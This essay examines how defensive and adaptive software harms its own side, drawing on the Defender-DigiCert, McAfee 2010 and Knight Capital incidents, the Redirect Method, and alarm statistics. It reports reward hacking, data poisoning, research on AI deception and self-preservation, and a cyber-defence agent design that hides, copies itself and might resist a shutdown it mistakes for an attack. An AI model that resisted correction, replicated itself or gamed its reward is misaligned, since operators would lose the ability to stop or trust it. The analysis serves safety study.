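# When defensive software harms its own side: adaptive security and marketing systems that get out of control

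## What the pattern is and how to recognise it

Defensive software detects or counters an adversary. Examples include antivirus programs, intrusion detectors, spam filters, and the bot filters that marketing firms use to keep fake visitors out of their advertising figures. Much of it changes its behaviour as new data or rules arrive, and much of it acts before a person has looked at what it found. Those abilities help against attackers who move quickly, but they also allow a system to block, delete or attack its own side, meaning its operator, the operator's customers and allies, and the machines, accounts and data they rely on.

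On 30 April 2026 Microsoft released an update for Defender, its antivirus program for Windows, and on some computers Defender then removed two root certificates of DigiCert, a company that vouches for the identity of websites and software publishers. Nothing was wrong with the certificates, but Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*, reported that some organisations took Defender's alert for a real infection and rebuilt whole systems. Microsoft corrected the rule within days, and the corrected version restored the certificates, according to iTnews' *Defender yanks root certs as Windows updates blocks backups* (2026).

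That was a mild accident. It shares several features with a more serious pattern, which has six elements:

1. Commercial origin. A company wrote the software to sell to many customers, so its authors do not know the particular network it runs on.
2. A new use. Someone has since applied it to a target, setting or user for which its makers neither designed nor tested it. This is repurposing.
3. Adaptation. Its behaviour changes while it is in use, through retraining, through updated rules, or through the decisions of an AI agent (an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools and computers).
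4. An adversary. Somebody wants to get past it, can watch how it reacts, and changes tactics accordingly.
5. Authority to act without approval. It can delete a file, lock an account or isolate a machine without waiting for a person. Such an action is an automated response.
6. Harm to the own side that is hard to stop. It damages what it should protect, and the operators cannot halt it promptly.

The certificate case has only some of these features. Defender is a commercial product, and it removed the certificates without waiting for approval. There was also an adversary. Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026) reports that earlier in April an attacker tricked DigiCert's support staff with a malicious file and obtained genuine code-signing certificates. Microsoft wrote the faulty rule in response. Defender adapted only in the mildest way, through a new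 rule sent out by the vendor. It was doing its ordinary job, not being put to a new use, and one further update ended the harm.

Together, the six elements form a threat model, an account of how harm could occur that engineers write in advance to find weak points. Its parts come from separate incidents and experiments, and the whole should not be read as a description of a past event. Each real case, from worms that hunted other worms to AI agents that broke into companies during tests, therefore needs checking against each of the six elements. A case that lacks adaptation may still be good evidence about authority to act.

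An outsider can check most elements of the pattern without knowing how the software works internally. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) take the same approach to AI systems in general in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, written for Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. They argue that knowledge of what such systems can do and tend to do is still too limited to build policy on. They look instead at the setting and purpose for which people deploy a system, how it can affect the world, and what permissions people give it. In these terms, a new use is a change in setting or purpose, and authority to act without approval is a permission.

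### From observation to update

An intrusion detector starts by collecting events. NIST's *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007), a bulletin from the US standards agency, describes sensors that read network traffic and programs on individual computers that record running processes, system logs, file access and settings changes. Antivirus programs and spam filters do something similar with files and messages.

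The software then judges whether an event is hostile. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), on which that bulletin is based, covers three ways of doing this. The software can compare the event with signatures, which are stored patterns that mark a file or piece of traffic as hostile. It can flag events that depart from a record of what is normal on that network. Or it can check whether an exchange between two machines follows the rules for that kind of exchange. All three methods rely only on traces, and innocent people leave suspicious traces. NIST's example is a user who mistypes a computer's address and accidentally tries to connect to a machine without authorisation. If the software treats that as an attack, the result is a false positive, meaning something harmless that the software judges hostile. Administrators can tune the rules,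 but looser rules miss more attacks and stricter ones catch more harmless events, so tuning mostly trades one kind of error for the other.

A mistaken judgement does no harm until something acts on it. Scarfone and Mell sort the possible responses into stopping the attack, changing the security environment (by reconfiguring a firewall, for instance) and changing the attack's content. The actions in Microsoft's *Automatic attack disruption* include cutting a suspicious device off from all communication and suspending a compromised account. If the system does either to a healthy device or an innocent user, it does the harm an attacker would like to do.

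Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities* describes the settings that control how much of this the business version of Defender does without a person. At full automation, the program acts on whatever it has classified as malicious, and staff can review and undo the action afterwards. At the intermediate levels, it waits for approval, either for every file or only for files in sensitive places such as the Windows system folder. A request that nobody answers within seven days counts as refused. Microsoft recommends full automation and made it the default for customer accounts created on or after 16 August 2020.

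Microsoft defends this by warning that waiting for approval may give malware time to spread to other devices, and by reporting that customers on full automation had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed than customers on lower levels. The speed argument is strong, but the 40% is a vendor's figure and leaves out the harmless files that the same setting removed. The better safeguard is probably the undo function. Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* describes how staff can release a contained device or re-enable a disabled account once they have finished investigating. This restores access, but it does not recover the working day of the person who could not log in, or the hours that administrators spent rebuilding a machine with nothing wrong with it.

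Finally, the software changes as vendors send out new signatures, administrators adjust rules, and learning systems retrain on what they have recently encountered. Kott (2023), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, describes a design that goes much further, developed in a NATO-based research project from 2016 to 2020. The agent would run on a computer, say in a military vehicle, and perform five functions: sensing its surroundings, planning a response, negotiating with other agents, carrying out the plan, and learning from the gap between its goals and its results. Kott calls it "a doer, not merely a watcher". The argument for this design is that the defence has to work alone, because human experts are scarce and good malware will cut or fake the link to any remote monitoring centre.

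Kott acknowledges that the agent may have to delete or quarantine software, and that it is "not entirely improbable" that the agent will break the friendly computer, disable important programs or corrupt data. The user has to weigh that risk against the losses from doing nothing, which Kott admits is "not fully comforting". The comparison is also hard to make, because a defender can count the machines that the agent broke but can only estimate how many attacks would have succeeded without it.

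### Cyber friendly fire

Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, worked from 2009 to 2014 on naming and defining this kind of harm. In *Towards a Research Agenda for Cyber Friendly Fire*, Greitzer, Clements and colleagues (2009) warned that a mistaken response to a real or imagined cyber attack could destroy friendly systems, just as soldiers can fire on their own troops. The laboratory's *Cyber Friendly Fire* (2011) defines cyber friendly fire as an intentional offensive or defensive action, meant to protect one's own systems or attack the enemy's, that "unintentionally harms the mission effectiveness of friendly or neutral forces".

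Under this definition, the action is deliberate and only the harm is unintended. Suppose an intruder breaks into the hosting company that runs a firm's website and email, and starts attacking the firm from there. If an administrator makes the sensible decision to block the hosting company's addresses and accidentally cuts off the firm's own email, that is friendly fire. Pulling the firm's internet connection to stop a data theft, knowing that customers will lose service, is not friendly fire, because the administrator accepted that harm in advance. "Mission effectiveness" means that harm is measured by the work that stops, even if every machine survives intact. The word "neutral" extends the definition to outsiders, which matters for programs that strike back at an attacker across other people's computers.

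The laboratory's researchers had human defenders in mind. The 2009 work drew on studies of combat, where the main contributors to friendly fire were stress, lack of sleep, poor awareness of the situation and weak training. Software does not get tired, but it can also lack awareness of the situation, such as which machine depends on which and what work each of them does. The definition also covers automated responses if the intention belongs to the operator who switched them on. This is a small and reasonable stretch of the original wording, since the operator did mean to have suspicious things blocked.

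### Four causes that look alike

A missing file or a locked account looks the same whatever led to it. At least four different things can.

The software may have a plain bug and do something its developers never intended, such as crashing the computer while reading a malformed update. Or it may run exactly as written and reach a wrong judgement, as in the certificate case. DigiCert's statement, Hanspal's *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware* (2026), reports that Microsoft confirmed "an error in their detection logic". The rule was so broad that it caught genuine certificates along with suspect ones. The line between a bug and a misjudgement is blurry, since somebody did write the bad rule, but a useful test is whether the program applied its rule correctly.

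An attacker may also have caused the error deliberately. A common method is poisoning, which means feeding a learning system data chosen to teach it the wrong thing. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue from Microsoft and Harvard, cites an experiment on a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a drug against blood clots. Researchers added malicious records at a rate of 8%, and the dose changed by about 75% for half of the patients. The catalogue also notes that poisoning does not require a break-in, because the attacker can submit data as any ordinary user would. An operator who searches the logs for an intrusion will find none and may wrongly conclude that the system made a mistake on its own.

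The remaining cause is a system that pursues its given objective too literally. This happens especially in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the highest total score. The rule that assigns the score is called the reward function. If it deducts points for every infected machine on a network, the program can score well by disconnecting healthy machines as a precaution. Siva Kumar and colleagues call this reward hacking, a mismatch between the stated reward and the true one. They class it as an unintentional failure, in which a system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". The same class includes failures that arise because conditions have changed since testing or because the tests were unrealistic. These usually appear as mistaken judgements, and repurposing a system makes both kinds more likely.

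Distinguishing the causes matters because they need different remedies. Operators can fix a bug with a patch and an overbroad rule by narrowing it. After data poisoning, they have to find and cut off the source of the bad data, or the retrained system will learn the same wrong behaviour. If the reward function is flawed, more training can make things worse, because a more capable learner finds more ways to exploit the flaw.

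An adversary can make the problem harder to diagnose even when the adversary did not cause it. Administrators who saw the DigiCert alert knew, or could quickly find out, that criminals had recently stolen certificates through DigiCert, so they had reason to treat the alert as genuine.

AI agents add further ways to fail, which Microsoft catalogued separately in *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). Stix and colleagues argue that even if researchers learned to give AI systems exactly the goals that people intend, some "pure malfunctions" would still occur, since nobody can rule them out in advance.

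### Three degrees of lost control

"Loss of control" has no settled meaning. Stix and colleagues found it used in aviation for an aircraft that leaves its intended flight path and in cybersecurity for unauthorised access to personal data, and they worry that using it loosely for AI will lead to false alarms. For defensive software, the fitting definition is the degree to which operators cannot predict, limit or promptly stop what their system does.

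The mildest form is surprise. The system does something its operators did not expect, they notice, and the behaviour stops when they change a setting or install a fix. Most false positives never get beyond this.

The middle cases are those where the operators know what is going wrong but cannot stop it in time. The faulty rule may already have reached many machines, the system may have cut the connection the operators need to reach it, or several automated programs may be acting at once with nobody sure which one is responsible. The software acts faster than the operators can respond, but it is not opposing them. Operators can also lose control more gradually. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes passive loss of control, in which people hand over decisions, under competitive pressure or out of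 trust, until these become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also predicts that loss of control will emerge gradually in most cases.

The severest degree is active resistance, in which the system works against attempts to correct it or shut it down. Uuk and colleagues regard this as different in kind, because such a system is much harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. They also assessed the evidence for it, using 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including strategic deception and self-preservation. Three of the researchers independently scored whether each study measured what it set out to measure, covered the whole property, and would hold outside the laboratory. No study scored high on the last criterion. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", meaning that supporting evidence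 exists but has serious gaps, not that the risk is small. The studies covered systems from mid-2025 or earlier, so the verdict does not settle the question for the agents of 2026.

Other definitions of loss of control count different accidents. The International AI Safety Report, as *Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes it, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". No antivirus error comes close to meeting that condition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses a broader definition that ties control to setting and achieving goals. On that view, people have long been able to lose some control to systems far below human ability.

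*The Missing Boundary* (2026) offers a formal test. Let *s* be the state of the environment, *a* the agent's action, and *A*(*s*) the set of actions that the operator has authorised in that state. The agent is out of control if *a* lies outside *A*(*s*), the action changes something that an observer can see, and no safeguard interrupts the change. The test ignores intentions, so it is easy to apply to logs. In cases of friendly fire, however, the result can depend on exactly what the operator authorised, which most operators have never had to specify. A notice on the website of Azerbaijan's computer emergency team, *Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert root certificates as malware*, describes the removal of the certificates as part of Defender's standard routine for dealing with threats. Defender stayed within bounds while it damaged the machines if the operator authorised "quarantine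 whatever Defender judges malicious", but not if the operator authorised only "quarantine malware".

Stix and colleagues instead grade loss of control by its consequences. A "deviation" causes limited harm and is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent, with harm up to human extinction. Damage and resistance do not always go together. An update that behaves unexpectedly but doesn't resist control can stop work in thousands of offices within an hour, while a program that resists deletion on one isolated test machine harms nobody.

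Defensive software can resist its operators without anything like a wish for power. Kott wants the agent to protect itself because the enemy will first try to find and destroy it. The agent should use stealth and camouflage to hide from malware and, in exceptional circumstances, copy itself to another friendly computer. The design also forbids it to harm or deceive friendly operators, but that rule works only as long as the agent can tell its operators from the enemy. An agent that mistook an administrator's shutdown command for an attack could use all of those defences against the administrator.

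## What changes when commercial software is moved to a new use

A program that works well in one job depends on facts about that job, which are often undocumented. Suppose a hospital buys a bot filter designed for advertising firms and puts it in front of its login page for patients and staff. The code is unchanged, but several of the assumptions behind it no longer hold.

A bot filter built for advertising can do more harm when a hospital uses it to control access. If 20,000 real people visit in a day and the filter has a false-positive rate of 0.5%, it rejects 100 of them. That hardly matters to an advertiser, who can treat visitors as interchangeable and whose figures are off by only half a per cent, but at a hospital the same error locks out 100 patients and nurses. The filter's assumptions about normal activity are also wrong for a hospital. Fifty visits in a minute from one internet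 address probably come from a bot if the page sells shoes, but a hospital's staff may share one address and all log in when a shift starts.

Mistakes also become harder to undo. An analyst at the advertising firm can restore a wrongly discarded click by recalculating a report, but restoring access later doesn't help a doctor who couldn't open a patient's record when it was needed. The analyst can probably also switch off the filter after noticing a fault. At the hospital, a fault can appear on a ward at night, when the person with the password may be a vendor employee who works only office hours.

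Retraining the filter on the hospital's own traffic might correct what it treats as normal activity, though learning during use has its own dangers. Retraining would not make a lockout easier to reverse or let ward staff switch the filter off. Without seeing any code, a hospital, or an army adopting a commercial AI agent for cyber operations, can check how easily a lockout can be reversed and who can switch the software off.

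### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Reuse can also go wrong on a much smaller scale, inside a single program. Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in shares listed in the United States. On 1 August 2012 its trading software lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The case is relevant to two elements of the pattern, the reuse of an old part and the difficulty of stopping software that acts without approval. It is not evidence about adversaries or learning, because neither was involved.

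*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock markets, traces the loss to a program called SMARS. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings. SMARS filled a customer's order, known as a parent order, by sending smaller child orders to the exchanges. It might split an order for 1,000 shares into ten child orders of 100.

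SMARS once had a function called Power Peg. A flag, or yes-or-no marker, switched it on, and a counter stopped it once the exchanges had filled the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where it could still run. In 2005 Knight moved the counter earlier in the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, if anything switched Power Peg on, it would send child orders without stopping.

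In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and Knight reused Power Peg's flag to switch it on. Reusing the flag was safe only if no server still held the old code. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a second check.

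On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag switched on Power Peg. SMARS responded to 212 customer orders by sending out millions of child orders, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's system registered that the 212 orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of stock it did not want and owing about $3.15 billion of stock it had sold without owning. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

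From about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 emails with the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. After the opening, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account for trades that the system could not match to orders. The account had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. The monitoring tool did not display the limits, sent no alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy.

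Knight's technology staff then looked for the fault while SMARS went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This was a reasonable response to trouble on the first day of a new version, but it made matters worse. Knight had not reversed the change in how it used the flag, so orders still arrived with the flag set. Without the new code, the flag switched on Power Peg on those seven servers too.

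Undo functions are therefore a weaker safeguard than they look. Microsoft could repair the DigiCert error because its corrected rule restored the certificates. At Knight, removing the latest change left the system in an untested state, because the old code had last worked properly before 2005.

It would have been safer to disconnect SMARS from the market and look for the fault afterwards. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff lacked the clear guidance they needed on when to do that. Without a rule agreed in advance, someone has only minutes to weigh the obvious harm of leaving customers' orders unfilled against a loss that the monitoring tool shows late and inaccurately, so it is not surprising that they kept looking for the bug. This was a loss of control of the middle degree. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action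 under a rule on brokers' access to the markets.

### The Redirect Method

The Redirect Method comes closer to the full pattern, since it put a commercial product to a quite different use, against an adversary. Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, developed it with partners including Moonshot CVE, a London start-up that works against violent extremism. They aimed to reach people looking online for material from Islamic State (IS), the jihadist group that then held territory in Iraq and Syria. They used Google's advertising system, which can show an advert to anyone who searches for a keyword the advertiser has chosen. Moonshot's *The Redirect* compares the method to the way companies advertise products based on what people search for.

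A company selling shoes wants to reach everyone who searches for shoes, but Jigsaw wanted to reach only people who sympathised with IS, and many others search for news about it. In a panel discussion transcribed in Brookings' *Disrupting ISIS Recruitment Online* (2016), Jigsaw's Yasmin Green said that to try to tell them apart, the team interviewed former members and supporters, then chose keywords that outsiders were less likely to use, such as IS slogans and the names of its media outlets. In Arabic, the name people used for IS was also a clue, because "Daesh" is derogatory and "al-Dawla" ("the state") is respectful.

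The adverts led to YouTube playlists of 116 existing videos by clerics, citizen journalists and people who had left IS. Green reported that over eight weeks the pilot reached 320,000 people, who together watched more than half a million minutes, an average of a little over a minute and a half each. The method has since been used in over 39 countries, according to the Radicalisation Awareness Network (2023), an EU network of practitioners.

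These are advertising figures, and a shoe seller can put up with crude measures such as clicks because sales eventually show whether the adverts worked. Jigsaw had no equivalent of a sale, and Green acknowledged that the team could not measure how many people had changed their minds about joining IS. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anwar al-Awlaki* adds the objection that nobody knows whether any of the viewers were on the path to radicalisation. Even long viewing times are ambiguous. Ross Frenett, Moonshot's co-founder, told the Brookings audience that people who gave the videos a thumbs-down still watched them through and went on to the next.

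RAND, a US research organisation, later evaluated the method using the same advertising data. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Can Online Ads Help Prevent Violent Extremism?* (2019), 3.2% of people who saw the adverts against jihadist content clicked on them, which matches an average advertising campaign. The rate for the adverts against far-right content was 2.2%. Viewers then watched for an average of 10 to 59 seconds, depending on the playlist. RAND could not show that this changed anyone's beliefs or behaviour, but the click rates do suggest that the targeting tool still worked for advertising to a very unusual audience.

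Moonshot's staff also used clicks to shape the campaign. They copied and varied the adverts that people clicked on and stayed with, and shut down the ones that failed. Click rates ranged from under 1% to over 10%, and the best performers were those that looked as though they might lead to IS material. Under one video, a handful of commenters asked whether it was an advert for IS. A shoe seller would keep the most-clicked advert, but in this campaign doing so pushed the adverts towards looking like IS material. The staff had to judge when this had gone too far, which software that chose adverts by click rate alone would not do.

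In 2017 YouTube adopted the idea for its own search page, promising to show a playlist of counter-extremist videos to people who searched for certain keywords. Counter Extremism Project researchers tested the search results in April 2018 and were three times more likely to find extremist videos than counter-extremist ones, according to CBS News' *YouTube's efforts to combat extremist videos falling short, researchers say*. The test used only four keywords over two days and covered the search results as a whole, so it does not show whether the playlists helped the people who watched them.

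Poor measurement is common in this field. *A systematic integrative review of counter-messaging communication campaigns* (Treacy, Reed and Glazzard, 2024) examined 30 evaluations of real campaigns against violent extremism and rated 21 of them low quality. None of the 30 set out to measure actual behaviour, and several reported audiences that already seemed to oppose extremist violence. The review also notes that targeting by keyword carries a risk, because campaigns that share topics and keywords with extremist videos may end up closely linked to them on social media and so lead viewers to the material the campaigns were meant to counter.

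Better evidence is possible, even with an ordinary advertising tool. *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread* (Jahani, Kolic et al., 2026) reports a trial on the social network X with 73,136 users in Nigeria who had engaged with posts expressing ethnic hatred. The researchers randomly assigned groups of users to receive either video adverts in which celebrities promoted tolerance or none. Advertisers normally want people to share an advert, but here sharing could have shown it to the comparison group, so the researchers had each advert automatically deleted and reposted whenever anyone interacted with it.

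Hate posts fell by 2.5% in the group assigned to the adverts, and by an estimated 5.5% among those who received one. About three quarters of the reduction lasted for the next four months. Total posting also fell, by 4.6%, so some of the effect may be people posting less about everything. The researchers found no significant effect among the half of users whose posts had been the most hateful beforehand. This is a reason to doubt that a short video has much effect on the people who worry security services most, although a trial about ethnic hatred in Nigeria cannot show whether the IS campaign worked.

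### A second target and a misdirected audience

Moonshot and its partners next turned the method on the American far right. The New York Times' *White Extremism Faces a Subversive Foe Online* described it as "repurposed against white supremacy". Frenett had already told the Brookings audience that this target would be harder to define, because in some countries views that once counted as extremist had moved into ordinary politics. He also said that a profile picture combining a swastika with a gun pointed at the camera was a crime in Britain but legal in the United States. The team would have to work out again which signs marked a person as dangerous.

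The best-documented mistake came in a US campaign that Moonshot ran in autumn 2020 with the Anti-Defamation League, which fights antisemitism. The Los Angeles Times' *Effort to stem online extremism accidentally pushed people toward an anarchist* (2021) reports that more than 600 people who had searched for armed groups may have seen a video by Justin King, who performs online as Beau of the Fifth Column. Moonshot learned from an anonymous complaint that its checks had missed parts of King's past, including support for anarchism. He also had a felony conviction and had made statements that many people regard as antisemitic. King told the newspaper he is not antisemitic or an extremist.

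The harm was probably small. The video was about unfair police suspicion of armed Black men and urged people of all races to work together, and the newspaper reported no viewer who became more extreme after watching it. Moonshot called the episode an error and a breakdown in its vetting, though Frenett did not rule out using King again. The clearest complaint came from King, whose licence let almost anyone use the video. Nobody had asked him, and he was worried that Moonshot had shown his face to people it thought might be violent. The campaign depended on videos made for other purposes, and Moonshot had vetted King's video more carefully than it had vetted King.

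### Questions for a reuse review

Each of these questions comes from something that went wrong, or nearly did, at Knight or in the Redirect Method.

1. Who besides the intended target will set the system off? Jigsaw needed keywords that separated sympathisers from the curious, and it had to find them separately in English and Arabic.
2. Which old functions are still installed, and what can switch them on? Nine years after Knight stopped using Power Peg, a single flag was enough.
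3. Do the existing limits cover the new use? Knight had a limit on how far an order's price could stray from the market price, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction, as all 212 were.
4. What did the measure of success stand for in the old use, and does it still? A click on an advert for shoes may lead to a sale, while a click on an advert about IS may come from a supporter, an opponent or a student.
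5. Could improving that measure make the system behave more like the adversary? Moonshot's most successful adverts were the ones that most resembled IS material.
6. Who made the borrowed material, and have they agreed to the new use? Moonshot had a usable licence for King's video but not his consent.
7. If staff remove the new version, what will the system do then, and has anyone tested it?
8. Who may disconnect the system, and at what point? Knight's staff had a screen that showed the positions without the limits, and no rule about when to act.
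9. Have related systems already failed in a similar way? In October 2011 one of Knight's trading desks went on using data from a weekend test when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that one system and did not ask whether its others could also send out bad orders.

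## How defensive software mistakes its own side for the enemy

Software can also harm its own side while doing the job it was built to do. An antivirus program has to classify a file as hostile or safe, usually in a fraction of a second and without information about who put it there or why. The kinds of mistakes it makes depend partly on how it classifies files.

### Signatures, learned models and departures from normal

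The narrowest signature is a fingerprint of one exact file. It almost never matches anything harmless, but an attacker can evade it by changing a single character in the file. Vendors therefore write looser signatures that cover a whole family of malware, for instance by listing a few stretches of code that the family shares. The looser the signature, the more likely it is that a harmless program contains the same code.

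A learned model replaces the hand-written pattern with a score. Developers train it on a large collection of files already labelled hostile or harmless, and it learns which features tend to go with each label. It can catch malware that nobody has seen before, which a signature rarely does. It is more likely to misjudge harmless software that looks unlike the harmless examples in the collection. A payroll tool that a firm's own staff wrote, and that runs on only 40 computers, was almost certainly not among them. If the tool has no publisher's certificate and reads a lot of personal files, it may score like a program that steals data.

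In *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (1994), Forrest, Perelson and colleagues borrowed a method from immunology to flag departures from normal. The body makes T cells, a kind of immune cell, with more or less random receptors, and an organ called the thymus destroys those that would attack the body's own proteins. The surviving cells respond only to foreign material. Somayaji's *Learning from the Immune System* calls the paper the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer.

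The program cuts the file it is protecting into short strings of equal length, which together count as "self". It then generates random strings, discards any that match a piece of self, and keeps the rest as detectors. If a detector later matches something in the file, the file must have changed, because no detector matched it before. Suppose the pieces of self include 1000, 1001 and 0011, and the random candidates are 0111, 1000, 0101 and 1001. The program discards 1000 and 1001 and keeps 0111 and 0101. If a virus later turns the piece 0011 into 0111, the detector 0111 matches it. With longer strings, exact matches are too rare to be useful, so the program counts two strings as matching when they agree in a set number of adjacent positions.

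In one experiment, 46 detectors caught a random change to one of 128 strings about 84% of the time. Producing them took roughly 35,000 random candidates. Each computer can have its own set of detectors, so one machine may catch a virus that another misses.

The method detects change, and much change is legitimate. In another test, the researchers added a short loop to a program's source code and recompiled it, as a programmer would before releasing an update. With only two detectors, the method noticed the change 74% of the time. Forrest and colleagues say that the method suits data that stays fairly stable, and that the data must be clean when the program makes its detectors. Few office computers stay stable for long. When an administrator installs a new program, the method may treat it as foreign even though it is needed, much as a patient's immune system can reject a transplanted kidney.

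### Why most alarms can be wrong

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a network produces a million events in a day, of which 100 are hostile. The detector catches 99% of the hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It raises 99 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so about 9% of its alarms are right.

The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. Let *h* be the share of events that are hostile, *d* the detection rate (the share of hostile events that the software flags) and *f* the false-positive rate (the share of harmless events that it flags). The share of alarms that are right is then

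*hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*f*)

In the example, *h* is 0.0001, *d* is 0.99 and *f* is 0.001. Improving *d* hardly helps, because even a detector that caught every attack would be right only 9.1% of the time. Reducing *f* helps a great deal:

| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 50% |
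| 0.001% | about 10 | 91% |

People tend to forget *h* when they judge a test, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this to a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even if the detector catches every intrusion, its false-positive rate has to be 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are right, and Axelsson expected that nobody would care about the alarms at that point. He doubted that any detector could reach 1 in 100,000 while catching at least half of the attacks.

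Axelsson acknowledged that his inputs were assumptions, since reliable counts of real intrusions were hard to get. His conclusion does not depend much on them, however, because the problem would persist unless attacks made up a large part of all activity.

Axelsson was thinking of one overworked security officer, who would learn to ignore the alarms because most of them were false. Software that responds automatically doesn't learn this. If it acts on every alarm in the example above, it hits about 1,000 harmless targets a day to stop 99 hostile ones.

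If a second detector with the same error rates examines only the events the first one flagged, and its mistakes are independent of the first one's, then 99% of the events that both flag are real attacks. Together they still catch 98% of attacks. Independence is hard to achieve, because two products that look for the same suspicious features tend to make the same mistakes.

### Shared files and administrators' tools

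False positives don't occur at random, although the calculation assumes they do. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues that researchers should analyse false positives as deeply as true positives. One reason to agree is that a vendor with a very low false-positive rate can still do enormous damage if the one file in a million it misclassifies is on every customer's computer.

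In March 2006, a McAfee antivirus update mistook hundreds of legitimate programs for an old Windows 95 virus and quarantined or deleted Microsoft Excel and others (Naraine, 2006, *McAfee Scrambles to Contain Virus Definition Gaffe*). Affected computers still started and could download the corrected update. Removing operating system files is riskier, because the computer may need them to recover.

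These system files are also the ones that defensive software has to examine most closely. Malware authors like to hide in system files and processes because every machine has them and users don't question them. If a vendor exempted them from scanning, attackers would know where to hide.

Administrators' work can look like an attack for a similar reason. An administrator who logs in to 500 computers in an hour, changes their security settings and installs a program on each behaves much like an intruder who has stolen the administrator's password. Attackers can also misuse the tools themselves. In April 2026, Microsoft blocked a driver (a program that works deep inside Windows), and several backup products that relied on it could no longer open their backup images properly. iTnews reported that older versions of the driver had a serious security flaw, described in a 2023 advisory. The flaw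 was real, so this was not strictly a false positive, but administrators trying to restore files from a backup still lost the use of their tool.

### McAfee, 21 April 2010

At 6 a.m. Pacific time on 21 April 2010, McAfee released signature file 5958, one of its almost daily updates. It contained a signature for W32/Wecorl.a, a virus that attacks Windows' program files and memory, according to a McAfee statement quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*. On computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3, the signature matched svchost.exe, a genuine part of Windows.

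Windows uses svchost.exe to run many of its background services, including networking. Malware often poses as one of these services, so a signature for a rogue service will probably have to name svchost.exe as the program that launched it, as BetaNews' *One very false positive* notes. BetaNews suspected that a single wrong character had made McAfee's signature target svchost.exe itself. In *Follow-up* (Jason, 2010), an IT worker who attended a question session with a McAfee engineer gives a less exact explanation, that the signature was not specific enough to catch the virus without also catching the Windows file.

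McAfee's program quarantined svchost.exe as it would a virus. Affected computers then lost their network connection, and many restarted repeatedly. Many firms distributed signatures through a central McAfee tool, and Bruneau (2010) noted in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* that this seemed to have spread the faulty signature file faster. The tool could not repair the affected computers because it needed the network connection they had lost.

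McAfee removed the file from its servers for corporate customers within about five hours, judging by updates Krebs on Security (2010) posted that day. This protected computers that had not yet received it. For the rest, McAfee (2010) published a manual repair procedure, which involved downloading the fix on a working computer, carrying it to each broken one, starting that one in Windows' stripped-down "safe mode" if necessary, and restoring svchost.exe. Even this could fail because, as BetaNews noted, svchost.exe also runs the service that reads USB sticks.

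The Independent's *Rogue McAfee update paralyzes PCs worldwide* (2010) reported that the update hit 8,000 of the 25,000 computers in the University of Michigan's health system and medical school, and 2,500 of 6,000 at a university hospital in Syracuse, New York. The head of a computer forensics firm estimated that each machine would need half an hour of manual work, or 4,000 hours at Michigan alone. According to AP's *McAfee antivirus program goes berserk, reboots PCs* (2010), Rhode Island Hospital sent emergency patients without serious injuries elsewhere and postponed some operations, though its spokeswoman said care continued using backup procedures.

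McAfee said the incident had affected less than 0.5 per cent of its consumer base and business accounts. The figure is not very informative, because a hospital group with 25,000 computers may be a single account. McAfee declined to say how many computers were involved, and outside guesses were as high as 300,000.

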